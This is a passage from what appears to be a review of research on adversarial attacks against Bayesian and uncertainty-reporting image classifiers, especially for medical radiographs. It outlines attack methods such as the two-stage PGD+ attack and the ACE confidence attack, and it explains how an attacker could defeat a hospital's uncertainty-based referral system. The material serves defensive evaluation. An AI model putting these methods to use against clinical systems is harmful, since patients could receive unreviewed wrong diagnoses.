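| First network, from 0.99 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.255 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The first change raises the average loss much more than the second does, so an attack on the average loss would select it even though it hardly affects the BNN's answer. Attacking the loss of the average prediction instead would select the second change, which turns an even split into a clear mistake.

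The third claim came from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed adding a penalty to BNN training to make the network more robust. According to Feng and colleagues, their test computed each gradient from a single randomly chosen network when it should have used the average prediction. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Each step that large moves every pixel to the edge of the budget, so PGD cannot make fine adjustments. Feng and colleagues corrected the gradient and reduced the step to a tenth of the budget. At a budget of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had reported the largest benefit, accuracy under PGD fell from 11.4% to 4.2%, and at 0.3 it fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

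### Accuracy after the corrections

Feng and colleagues then attacked Carbone and colleagues' type of BNN again on MNIST. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | FGSM, reported | PGD, reported | No attack, retested | FGSM, retested | PGD, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 97.0 | 95.89 | 11.62 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 93.8 | 97.35 | 51.45 | 0.07 |

Guessing at random among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so PGD defeated both networks completely. But some of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% must be due to the larger attack budget rather than the corrected code. The original test used a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps, while the new one used 0.3 and 40 steps. Feng and colleagues do not mention the difference in budget in their comparison. The retest also corrected several errors at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered.

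The comparison with ordinary networks is more informative, because it uses the same attack and budget for both. Feng and colleagues trained BNNs by four methods, including function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over a network's outputs instead of its weights. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 and 0.1, and an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Each attack step used 10 networks sampled from the posterior, and the final prediction averaged the outputs of 100. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

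| Method | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational inference | 0.6 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

On CIFAR-10, all the networks classified between 93% and 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only about 4% to 5% under PGD. Function-space variational inference gave no advantage when the attack took 40 steps. The FGSM column alone would be misleading, because under that weaker attack the method appears to make a network nearly twice as robust.

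Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of smaller budgets, because the larger ones might make every undefended network fail and so hide a real advantage. They still found no marked advantage for BNNs. Accuracy at the smaller budgets varied a good deal with the random starting point and the training settings, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. They also cite a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, which found no difference between an HMC-trained BNN and an ordinary network on the same two sets of small images.

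### Does the uncertainty give the attack away?

A BNN that misclassifies an attacked image could still be useful if its uncertainty were high. Feng and colleagues repeated the cats-and-dogs test with the code corrected and a perturbation budget of 10 grey levels. Rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest, even against the ten-step attack from the original study. Epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty.

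They then designed an attack on both the class and the uncertainty, which they call PGD+.

1. Take the class that the BNN predicts for the original image, and run 40 steps of PGD to make the BNN abandon it.
2. From there, run 40 more steps to lower the total uncertainty, staying within the same budget around the original image.

The attacker does not need to know the true label for this attack. Feng and colleagues found it more effective than attacking the class alone for 80 steps or attacking class and uncertainty together.

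To score detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain first, from 0% to 99% of the set. The score, called average selective accuracy, is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over these rejection rates. If the BNN gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, accuracy stays at 50% under random rejection. They give the best possible score in this case as 87.5%, for a detector that rejects all the attacked images first, and the worst as 12.5%, for one that rejects all the clean images first.

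Those two limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the detector rejects more images, which is only roughly true. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, rejecting 40 attacked ones leaves 100 correct answers out of 160, or 62.5%, whereas a straight line would give 70%. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%, so a score near 20% is close to the worst possible.

The next table gives the scores in per cent.

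| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

Except for HMC on MNIST, every score is below 50%, so a hospital using such a detector would do better to pick images for review at random. Plain PGD was often enough to cause this, even though it ignored the uncertainty. But when Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked images with ones containing random noise, with a standard deviation equal to the attack budget, every score was about 98% or higher.

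HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its uncertainty estimates still scored 60.2% against the two-stage attack, a little under a third of the way from chance to perfect detection. Feng and colleagues write that all the methods failed and came quite close to the minimum, which is wrong for this result, though they say elsewhere that HMC was more robust on the uncertainty tests than the methods that need less computation. The result is weak evidence that a better approximation to the posterior gives more trustworthy uncertainty, because HMC scored below chance on Fashion-MNIST and an attack designed for it might have lowered its MNIST score further.

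A third test gave the BNNs images of the wrong kind, such as clothing sent to a digit classifier. BNNs normally report high uncertainty for such images. A PGD attack that lowered the uncertainty of the clothing images made the digit classifiers accept them and reject real digits. The HMC network's score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, and the other three networks' scores fell to 20% or less. In a clinic, a similar attack could make a chest radiograph classifier accept a doctored image of a knee and refer genuine chest films for review.

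### Testing a Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues turned these mistakes into advice for anyone testing a BNN:

- Attack the loss of the average prediction, and make sure the code applies softmax only once.
- Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and any other random parts switched on.
- Watch the size of the gradients throughout the attack. If they shrink to zero, suspect a numerical problem.
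- Increase the budget to see whether the model can be broken. If it can, check whether hidden gradients had protected it at smaller budgets. If it still holds, try attacking an ordinary network whose weights come from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
- If PGD still fails, use a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack, a standard collection that includes one that needs no gradients.
- Design the attack for the whole system. If the system refers uncertain cases to a person, attack the uncertainty as well as the class.

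The advice about increasing the budget is the easiest to apply. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, leaving nothing to classify. If a model still seems accurate at that budget, the attack must be faulty.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, noted that others had already defeated BNNs by attacking several sampled networks at once, and that this takes a lot of computation. The computation matters little to an attacker who needs only one successful image, but it is a burden for a developer who has to check thousands of images on several models to test thoroughly. Developers are therefore strongly tempted to run a weaker test that needs less computation.

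The same errors spread to later work. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for a method that trains BNNs to resist attack. There, the errors had raised an HMC network's accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images from about 6% to 40%.

### What remains of the theory

Feng and colleagues accept the vanishing gradient theorem, and there is good evidence for cancellation in simple cases. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks on two-input data that lay on a known line, so they could measure the slope at right angles to it. In one series of HMC-trained networks, the average slope fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network with 512 units. These results match the theory, but data on a line in two dimensions are weak evidence about radiographs.

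In newer image tests by Bortolussi and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST failed on 86.4% of images for an HMC-trained BNN, 50.8% for one trained by variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. The code that Feng and colleagues reproduce comes from the 2020 experiments, so it is unclear whether they reran the newer tests. These tests still use the weaker attack, which averages the gradients of the separate losses. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that stronger attacks did little more damage to the BNNs than FGSM. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if all the attacks were following the same uninformative gradient.

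They also tried ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It changed the BNNs' predictions much less than those of ordinary networks. This is better evidence because ZOO does not rely on the software's gradients. But the budgets differed between HMC, variational inference and ordinary training, so the results are not directly comparable. Rounding can also defeat ZOO, since a probability stored as exactly 1 may not change when a pixel changes slightly.

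This paper appeared in a journal issue dated April 2025, but the journal had accepted it in March 2024, before Feng and colleagues made their criticism public, so it was not a reply to them. Bortolussi and colleagues concede that approximations to the posterior that take little computation may offer no protection, but hope that better ones will produce robust networks.

Feng and colleagues' experiments cannot rule that out, because they used HMC only briefly and on a network with about 100,000 weights. An appendix describes a run on 10,000 digits that took 20 small steps per sample, discarded 100 samples and kept another 100. Izmailov and colleagues' runs were far larger. Someone who believes in the theory can reasonably say that nobody has yet attacked a network close to the true posterior. But nobody can currently say how close a given BNN is, so this argument does not help a hospital choose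 a classifier.

The test images are a more serious limitation for medicine. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are 28 pixels a side and CIFAR-10 photographs are 32, whereas a radiograph classifier typically takes 224 or more. All the attacks in the main comparison were white-box, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether BNNs resist transfer attacks by someone who cannot sample from the posterior. The results include enough clear failures to reject the claim that BNNs are inherently robust, but they do not show how accurate a Bayesian radiograph classifier would be under attack.

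### Newer tests

At least one later paper has adopted Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs against several kinds of attack, and its tests include PGD+ and an attack that tries to maximize the entropy. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) extends attacks to Bayesian models in general, including linear regression and a BNN, and uses sampling to estimate the gradients.

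The weaker style of testing is still in use. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, compared a BNN, an ensemble, an ordinary network and a random-set network, which assigns degrees of belief to groups of classes as well as single classes. Under FGSM on MNIST, with budgets up to 0.05, the BNN was the most accurate at small budgets but lost accuracy sharply at larger ones, while the random-set network's accuracy stayed about the same. The thesis counts this stability as robustness, and also reports tests with PGD. Following Feng and colleagues' advice would mean watching the gradients during the attack and raising the budget further to see whether the network can be broken.

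## What have tests of uncertainty-reporting classifiers on medical images found?

Tests have found that uncertainty usually rises as images get noisier, but they have shown much less about adversarial attacks. The most detailed study of attacks seems to have used weak ones, yet the uncertainty scores still failed to flag many wrong answers. Most other studies tested only unaltered images. Those that used chest radiographs found that Bayesian versions of a network often classify worse than the ordinary version, while ensembles can do slightly better.

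### Passing variance through a network

In *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2022), Ahmed, Dera and colleagues called their Bayesian networks "inherently robust" and reported accuracy gains of more than 10%. They trained 18-layer ResNets on three public collections: PathMNIST (nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides), DermaMNIST (seven types of skin lesion) and OrganAMNIST (11 organs on abdominal CT scans). The images are only 28 by 28 pixels.

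Their method, variational density propagation, comes from earlier work by Dera, Bouaynaya, Rasool and others. It is a form of variational inference that calculates uncertainty in one pass, without sampling any networks.

1. Training gives every weight a mean and a variance.
2. Each layer passes on both numbers. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.6 and 0.8, and their weights have means of 2 and −1 and a variance of 0.1 each. The score then has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.6² × 0.1 + 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.1.
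3. At each non-linear step, the method treats the curve as a straight line near the mean and multiplies the variance by the square of the slope.
4. Softmax is the last such step. With two classes its slope is p(1 − p), so a score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60 with a variance of about 0.0058.

Nothing is random at test time, so an attacker does not have to average over sampled networks.

The last step can shrink the reported variance even when the weights are no more certain. If the score were 6 and its variance still 0.1, the probability would be 0.998 and the reported variance about 9,500 times smaller. An attack that pushes the score of a wrong class high enough will therefore tend to reduce the reported uncertainty as well.

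The straight-line approximation can also produce impossible variances. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, but the median estimate for misclassified organ images under one attack was 21.39. These estimates may still rank images by certainty.

### Uncertainty under noise and under attack

Ahmed and colleagues set a threshold on the variance, and the network gave no decision on images above it. The table shows the results, in per cent, for PathMNIST with the strictest of their three fixed thresholds. "Referred" is the share of images that got no decision. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it has no fixed budget.

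| Images | Accuracy on all | Referred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.3 | 50.3 | 96.8 |
| Low Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 65.4 | 74.2 | 97.4 |
| High Gaussian noise | 35.0 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 81.0 | 49.3 | 96.6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 48.8 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 21.0 | 56.8 | 31.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 13.8 | 56.8 | 22.5 |
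| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 45.3 | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 43.8 | 62.3 | 98.7 |

The accuracy gains come entirely from leaving images out. Under Gaussian noise, they averaged 24 percentage points on the pathology images and about 16 on the other two sets, but the network gave no decision on just over half the images. It would also have sent half the unaltered pathology images to a person. The researchers chose the fixed thresholds using results on the test images, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse.

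Within those limits, the method worked well against noise. As noise increased, the network referred more images, and its accuracy on the rest stayed above 93%. A hospital would soon notice that its software was referring nearly every image, and could check the scanner.

When the FGSM attack's budget rose from 0.005 to 0.01, however, the network referred fewer images, even though its accuracy on all images fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. At the larger budget, which is about two and a half grey levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, more than two thirds of the answers it still gave were wrong. Under the PGD attack, it gave answers for 98 of 400 images, and 32 of those were wrong.

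A second version of the method did worse. It used another network, trained on clean and noisy images, to choose a threshold for each image. Under PGD attacks on PathMNIST, accuracy on the images it did not refer for review was 43.9% or 42.7%, depending on the settings, compared with 45.3% on all images, so referring images at random would have been slightly better.

The good result against Carlini–Wagner is less impressive because Ahmed and colleagues set the attack's confidence margin to zero. With that setting, the attack only has to move an image just across the boundary between two classes, and the network's uncertainty should be high near that boundary. An attacker who wanted to avoid referral would set a larger margin.

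The variance of the wrong answers also tended to fall as the attack grew stronger. This table shows the median variance for misclassified images under FGSM, from the smallest of the four budgets to the largest.

| Images | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 1.58 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skin | 2.74 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Organs | 1.23 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

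Part of this fall probably comes from a change in which images the network got wrong. With the smallest budget, most errors were on images it would have misclassified without an attack, and it reported high uncertainty on those. Larger budgets added errors on images it had previously classified correctly. These new errors soon outnumbered the old ones on the pathology and organ images, while on the skin images their share grew but probably stayed below half. If this explanation is right, it still weakens the detection argument, because the network reports less uncertainty on the errors an attacker causes than on its ordinary mistakes.

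On the pathology and organ images, the variance rose again with the largest budgets, 0.1 and 1.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1.2 is larger than the range from black to white. Uncertainty seems to respond when an image has visibly become something else, but a person would also notice that change.

### How strong were the attacks?

The claim of inherent robustness rests on a comparison with ordinary networks of the same design. The next table gives accuracy in per cent.

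| Images | Attack | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | None | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Pathology | FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 35.0 | 48.8 |
| Pathology | PGD, ε = 0.005 | 30.0 | 45.3 |
| Pathology | PGD, ε = 0.008 | 0.3 | 42.8 |
| Pathology | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Skin | None | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Skin | FGSM, ε = 0.004 | 32.3 | 64.5 |
| Skin | PGD, ε = 0.004 | 35.3 | 63.5 |
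| Organs | None | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Organs | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Organs | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 43.0 | 63.0 |

The Bayesian networks look more robust here, but there are good reasons to doubt that the attacks were strong enough to test them. PGD took 50 steps and should have lowered accuracy far more than FGSM, which took one. Against the Bayesian networks, it lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3.5 percentage points more than FGSM did. Each test used 400 images, so chance alone could move each accuracy figure by about five points.

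The step size explains part of this. Every PGD step was 2/255, or 0.0078, which is larger than the whole budget on the pathology and skin images and too large for fine adjustments. When Ahmed and colleagues raised the pathology budget to 0.008, just above the step size, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 30% to 0.3%. The larger budget alone is unlikely to explain this drop, since FGSM with a budget of 0.01 left the same network at 16.3%.

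The Bayesian network hardly changed in that test, but that may not mean it is robust. A single step of FGSM with a budget of 0.01 cut its accuracy to 21.0%, half its accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.008. PGD should not do so much less damage with 50 steps and four fifths of the budget, so it was most likely following a poor gradient.

One possible cause is the double softmax that Feng and colleagues found in other tests of Bayesian networks. A variance-propagating network already applies softmax to its output, and the standard FGSM and PGD attacks in Torchattacks, the library used here, apply it again when they compute the loss. Ahmed and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this. Rounding is another possible cause, because the tiny variances on many organ images suggest probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. Their code is public, so someone could check both explanations.

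About two thirds of the skin images in the collection behind DermaMNIST show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would be about 67% accurate, and no attack could change its answer. The Bayesian network did no better than this under attack, with 64% accuracy. It may have resisted the attacks partly by favouring the most common answer, which would also explain why heavy noise lowered its accuracy only to 62% while the ordinary network fell to 11%.

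Although none of Ahmed and colleagues' attacks was designed to lower the variance, the Bayesian network's uncertainty could still be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Under PGD with a budget of 0.008, the median variance was 0.65 for correct answers and 0.44 for wrong ones. They mention this in their discussion but report no referral results for that budget.

### What Bayesian methods cost on clean radiographs

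Making a classifier report uncertainty can also worsen its performance on ordinary X-rays. Nolde and Lasowski reported the largest loss in *Comparing a deterministic and a Bayesian classification neural network for chest diseases*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 to recognise 14 findings, then replaced its layers with Bayesian ones trained by variational inference. On 432 test X-rays, AUROC fell from 0.834 with the ordinary network to 0.658 with the Bayesian one.

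That result took a good deal of effort. Their first Bayesian version fell to 0.5, which is chance. They tried other training settings and gave more weight to films with disease. They also started from a network trained on everyday photographs, but this made no difference. A small Bayesian network had worked well on handwritten digits, where it was 98.4% accurate and appropriately uncertain when shown an image of a letter.

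Nolde and Lasowski measured an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.212 and an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.0085. They attributed the high aleatoric figure to the low resolution of the images and to objects such as pacemakers, but the Bayesian network's predictions explain it more simply. For each finding, their formula averages p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This value cannot exceed 0.25, and the network gave nearly every finding a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 on most films. A probability of 0.7 gives 0.21. The ordinary network did much better with the same images, so the problem was the Bayesian network's training, even though most of the measured uncertainty was aleatoric, the kind meant to come from the data.

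Attacking such a network would be a poor test of its robustness. If its output is nearly the same for every patient, small changes to the pixels may not change that output much, and the network could look robust because it has learned so little.

Other approximations need less computation. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Chest X-Ray Image Classification using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhao and Rubin used SWAG, which trains an ordinary network for a few more rounds, records how its weights change, and fits a bell curve to them. They drew ten networks from that curve for each prediction. On 234 CheXpert films with five possible findings, SWAG lowered the average AUROC for four of five network designs by 0.005 to 0.044 and raised it for the fifth, DenseNet-121, from 0.884 to 0.894. Differences of a few thousandths mean little with so few films.

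Referring uncertain films helped for some findings but not others. With DenseNet-201, the design that lost the most performance, Liu and colleagues found that the Bayesian network beat the ordinary one at detecting fluid around the lungs once it referred about 10% of films. For fluid in the lungs, it had to refer about 55% to do so. For an enlarged heart, referral did not improve the AUROC.

Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, found that Monte Carlo dropout lowered the AUROC on ChestX-ray14 from 0.847 to 0.836. They put dropout only before the final layer, so all 30 passes shared the same image features. An ensemble of nine networks reached 0.856.

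Laksara and Thayasivam abandoned dropout mainly because of an expected calibration error of 0.76, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. For a yes-or-no prediction, a gap of d between the stated probability and the true frequency adds at least 2d² to the average cross-entropy. A gap of 0.76 would therefore require a cross-entropy of at least 1.15, but the paper reports 0.25. The code may have compared the probability of disease, which is usually low, with the share of correct answers, which is usually high.

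The ensemble's advantage is also smaller than it appears, because its best single member scored 0.851 and the researchers picked the nine members from 14 candidates partly by their results on the test films. Still, there is no sign that ensembling reduces accuracy on clean radiographs. In *Uncertainty quantification in multi-class image classification using chest X-ray images*, Whata, Dibeco and colleagues (2024) also found that ensemble methods beat a plain BNN. They used a much smaller collection of 1,877 films showing COVID-19, pneumonia or healthy lungs.

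Uncertainty can still be useful on clean films. *Quantifying and Leveraging* trained a network to estimate its classification uncertainty on chest radiographs from more than 85,000 patients. Rejecting fewer than a quarter of the cases raised the AUROC by 8%, to 0.91, and high uncertainty tended to coincide with mistakes by human readers. This is good evidence for using uncertainty to find hard films, but it doesn't show that uncertainty would reveal an attack, in which someone alters an easy film so that the network misclassifies it.

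### Tests on heart signals and on segmentation

The most relevant test of an ensemble under attack used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, instead of images. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, were concerned that the networks in an ensemble often learn the same features and so fail together, and they tried two remedies. One penalises the networks during training when their internal features are correlated, and the other gives each network a different frequency band of the signal.

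They adapted two white-box attacks to target every network in the ensemble at once. This is a much better test than attacking one member and relying on the perturbation to transfer to the others. The attacks were PGD and a smoothed version of it, which was included because ordinary PGD leaves square-edged marks that don't occur in real heart signals. On single-channel recordings, combining the two remedies gave the best "uncertainty accuracy" under the stronger attacks, meaning the share of cases in which the ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

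An ensemble would score 100% on that measure if it misdiagnosed every attacked recording but was uncertain about all of them. Wiedeman and Wang report that splitting the signal by frequency improved uncertainty accuracy but not diagnostic accuracy, so some of the benefit is in flagging cases for referral. That could be valuable in a clinic, but the attacks targeted the diagnosis. An attacker who also tried to keep the networks in agreement might undo the benefit. Results may also differ for radiographs, since they have far more inputs for an attacker to change.

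Researchers have also applied variance propagation to segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour pixel by pixel. *SUPER-Net* (2021) produces an outline and a map of uncertainty together. In tests on MRI and CT scans with noise and attacks, it was more accurate than competing methods and gave higher uncertainty in affected areas. The map can show a doctor where to look, unlike a single score for a whole radiograph. But these results do not show whether a diagnostic classifier would flag a wrong label. In *Testing the Trust* (2026), some of the same researchers, including Carannante and Bouaynaya, called for more rigorous checks of Bayesian segmentation before clinical use.

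Papers on newer classifiers still often rely on evidence other than tests under attack. *BUCAN* (Sagar, 2026) describes a Bayesian classifier for images of the retina, skin, digestive tract and egg cells as suitable for reliable use in clinics. Its summary reports better accuracy, calibration and interpretability than earlier networks, but these results don't show how the classifier behaves under attack.

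### The studies compared

The table lists the classification studies. "None reported" means that the study describes no adversarial attack.

| Study | Data | Uncertainty method | Attack strength | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Pathology, skin and CT organ images | Variance propagation, with no randomness to allow for | Weak: FGSM, badly tuned PGD, and Carlini–Wagner with no confidence margin | Referral worked under noise but let through many errors under FGSM and PGD |
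| Wiedeman and Wang | Electrocardiograms | Ensembles | Stronger: white-box, aimed at all the networks, but only at the diagnosis | More varied networks gave better uncertainty under strong attacks |
| Nolde and Lasowski | ChestX-ray14 | Variational inference, 50 samples | None reported; some Gaussian noise | AUROC 0.658, against 0.834 for an ordinary network |
| Liu and colleagues | CheXpert | SWAG, 10 samples | None reported | AUROC lower in four of five designs |
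| Laksara and Thayasivam | ChestX-ray14 | Monte Carlo dropout; ensemble of nine | None reported | AUROC 0.836 and 0.856, against 0.847 |
| Whata and colleagues | COVID-19 and pneumonia radiographs | BNN, dropout and ensembles | None reported | Ensembles beat the plain BNN |
| *Quantifying and Leveraging* | Chest radiographs | Learned uncertainty | None reported | AUROC up 8% after rejecting under a quarter of cases |
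| Sagar | Retina, skin, digestive tract and egg cells | Bayesian classifier | None reported | Better accuracy and calibration than earlier networks |

None of the image studies in the table used an adaptive attack. The evidence about noise is better, but the detailed results come from one study of very small images. The failures under weak attacks are more informative than the successes, because a stronger attack can only make those failures worse.

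### The missing radiograph experiment

Nobody appears to have published a full adaptive attack on a Bayesian chest radiograph classifier that performs well on clean images. This gap may be narrower than it looks in the table, because *Exploring the effects of adversarial data and model robustness*, from Towson University, is about epistemic uncertainty on chest radiographs specifically.

Existing methods would be enough for the experiment. Researchers could train an ordinary DenseNet-121, a Monte Carlo dropout version, a deep ensemble and a SWAG network on the same full-size radiographs, then check that all four detect disease about equally well. They would then attack all four under Feng and colleagues' rules, starting with a budget of one grey level. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* offers a suitable set of attacks, including one-step PGD, 50-step PGD and PGD+.

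*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) is a useful model for the referral part. It compared classifiers of small everyday photographs on clean, attacked and corrupted images, keeping the network designs and training conditions the same, and measured how well each classifier's uncertainty picked out its errors. Several forms of adversarial training made networks more accurate under attack but made their uncertainty worse at picking out errors. A radiograph study that measured only robust accuracy could miss this.

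Researchers should set the referral threshold using clean films outside the test set, so that the system refers a share radiologists could read, perhaps 10% or 20%. The most useful result would be the number of wrong diagnoses the system issues without referral per 1,000 attacked films, compared with the number per 1,000 films with random noise of equal size. If a Bayesian network or an ensemble issued far fewer wrong diagnoses on attacked films than the ordinary network, even under PGD+, that would be the first solid evidence that reporting uncertainty protects patients from this kind of attack.

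## Can an attacker change the reported uncertainty and leave the diagnosis alone?

Yes, and this usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing the diagnosis. In tests on everyday photographs, researchers have made classifiers report higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones without changing the predicted labels. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack, even while its referral system sent the wrong films to the radiologist. Adversarial training seems to limit the damage, but the evidence is mixed and none of it comes from radiographs.

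An uncertainty attack of this kind solves the following problem:

minimise or maximise U(x + η) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε and ŷ(x + η) = ŷ(x)

An over-confidence attack minimises the reported uncertainty, and an under-confidence attack maximises it. An attacker does the most harm to a referral system by lowering the uncertainty on images the model gets wrong and raising it on images the model gets right. Unlike these attacks, PGD+ changes the predicted class first and then lowers the uncertainty.

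When a single network chooses between two classes, its uncertainty depends only on how far its predicted probability is from 0.5. Lowering the probability of the true class therefore makes the network less sure when it is right and more sure when it is wrong. The most harmful uncertainty attack on such a network is thus an ordinary attack that stops just before a correct diagnosis changes. Ma and colleagues' chest radiograph classifier got nearly every film wrong after changes of 0.3 grey levels, so changes no larger than that should be enough to make its uncertainty misleading.

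### What happens to the referred films

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 radiographs and gets 100 wrong. The hospital refers the 200 most uncertain to a radiologist, and these include 70 of the errors. Of the other 800 radiographs, the model got 30 wrong, or 3.75%.

Now an attacker makes all 100 wrong answers look more certain than any right answer. The radiologist receives 200 films that the model got right, and all 100 errors remain among the other 800, an error rate of 12.5%. The model's accuracy over all 1,000 films is still 90%. The radiologist agrees with it on every referred film and might conclude that the model is doing unusually well.

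The attacker doesn't have to know which answers are wrong. If the hospital refers films whose uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, an over-confidence attack on every film stops all referrals. All 1,000 cases then get the model's diagnosis without review, and 10% of those diagnoses are wrong.

An under-confidence attack on every film sends the radiologist 1,000 films instead of 200. If the department has time for only 200 and picks them at random, it will catch about 20 errors and miss about 80 in the other 800. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classes this as an attack on the system's availability, because staff may start to disregard a model that reports high uncertainty on every film.

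### Keeping the label fixed

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) appear to have been the first to attack a classifier's uncertainty estimates while holding the predicted class fixed, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their method, ACE (attack on confidence estimation), has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the pixels.
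2. If the prediction is right, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted class changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If that fails, leave the image alone.

They tested ACE on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Their main measure is the error rate among the images the model does not refer, averaged over all referral rates. The table shows this average in per cent for white-box attacks.

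| Model and source of uncertainty | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4 | 15.5 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 |
| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.3 |

Accuracy stayed the same in every row, apart from small random variation with dropout. ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of the photographs, so uncertainty scores unrelated to correctness would give an average error of 24%, and the worst possible ranking would give about 58%. The attack came close to the worst case with the larger budget. Ensembles helped noticeably only with the smaller budget.

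That smaller budget is about an eighth of a grey level, so rounding the pixel values to save the image as an 8-bit file would erase the attack. It would also erase many perturbations made with the larger budget, because the halving in step 3 reduced the average change for ResNet-50 to about 0.6 grey levels.

Some of Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacks made larger changes that would survive. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten substitute ResNet-50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. With a budget of 0.05, which averaged five to eight grey levels after halving, the average error rose from 7.0% to 45.7% for ResNet-50 and from 6.9% to 30.1% for EfficientNet, a different architecture.

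Against Monte Carlo dropout, perturbations computed on a single pass with dropout off did more damage at ε = 0.005 than perturbations aimed at the entropy of 30 dropout passes. The single-pass perturbations also worked when the variance between passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, determined which images to refer. For MobileNetV2, the average error then rose from 12.0% to 62.4%.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which images to refuse. One version accepted 78% of CIFAR-10 photographs and misclassified 0.67% of those. Under attack, at the same acceptance rate, it misclassified 8.29% of the photographs it accepted. The network misclassified 6.46% of all the photographs, so it must have accepted nearly all the ones it got wrong, as in the worst case of the radiograph example.

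ACE requires the true labels, and Galil and El-Yaniv concede that these may be hard to get for a large attack. They suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. A clinic that wanted to manipulate the results for its own patients would often know the diagnoses already.

### Ensembles, distances and outlines

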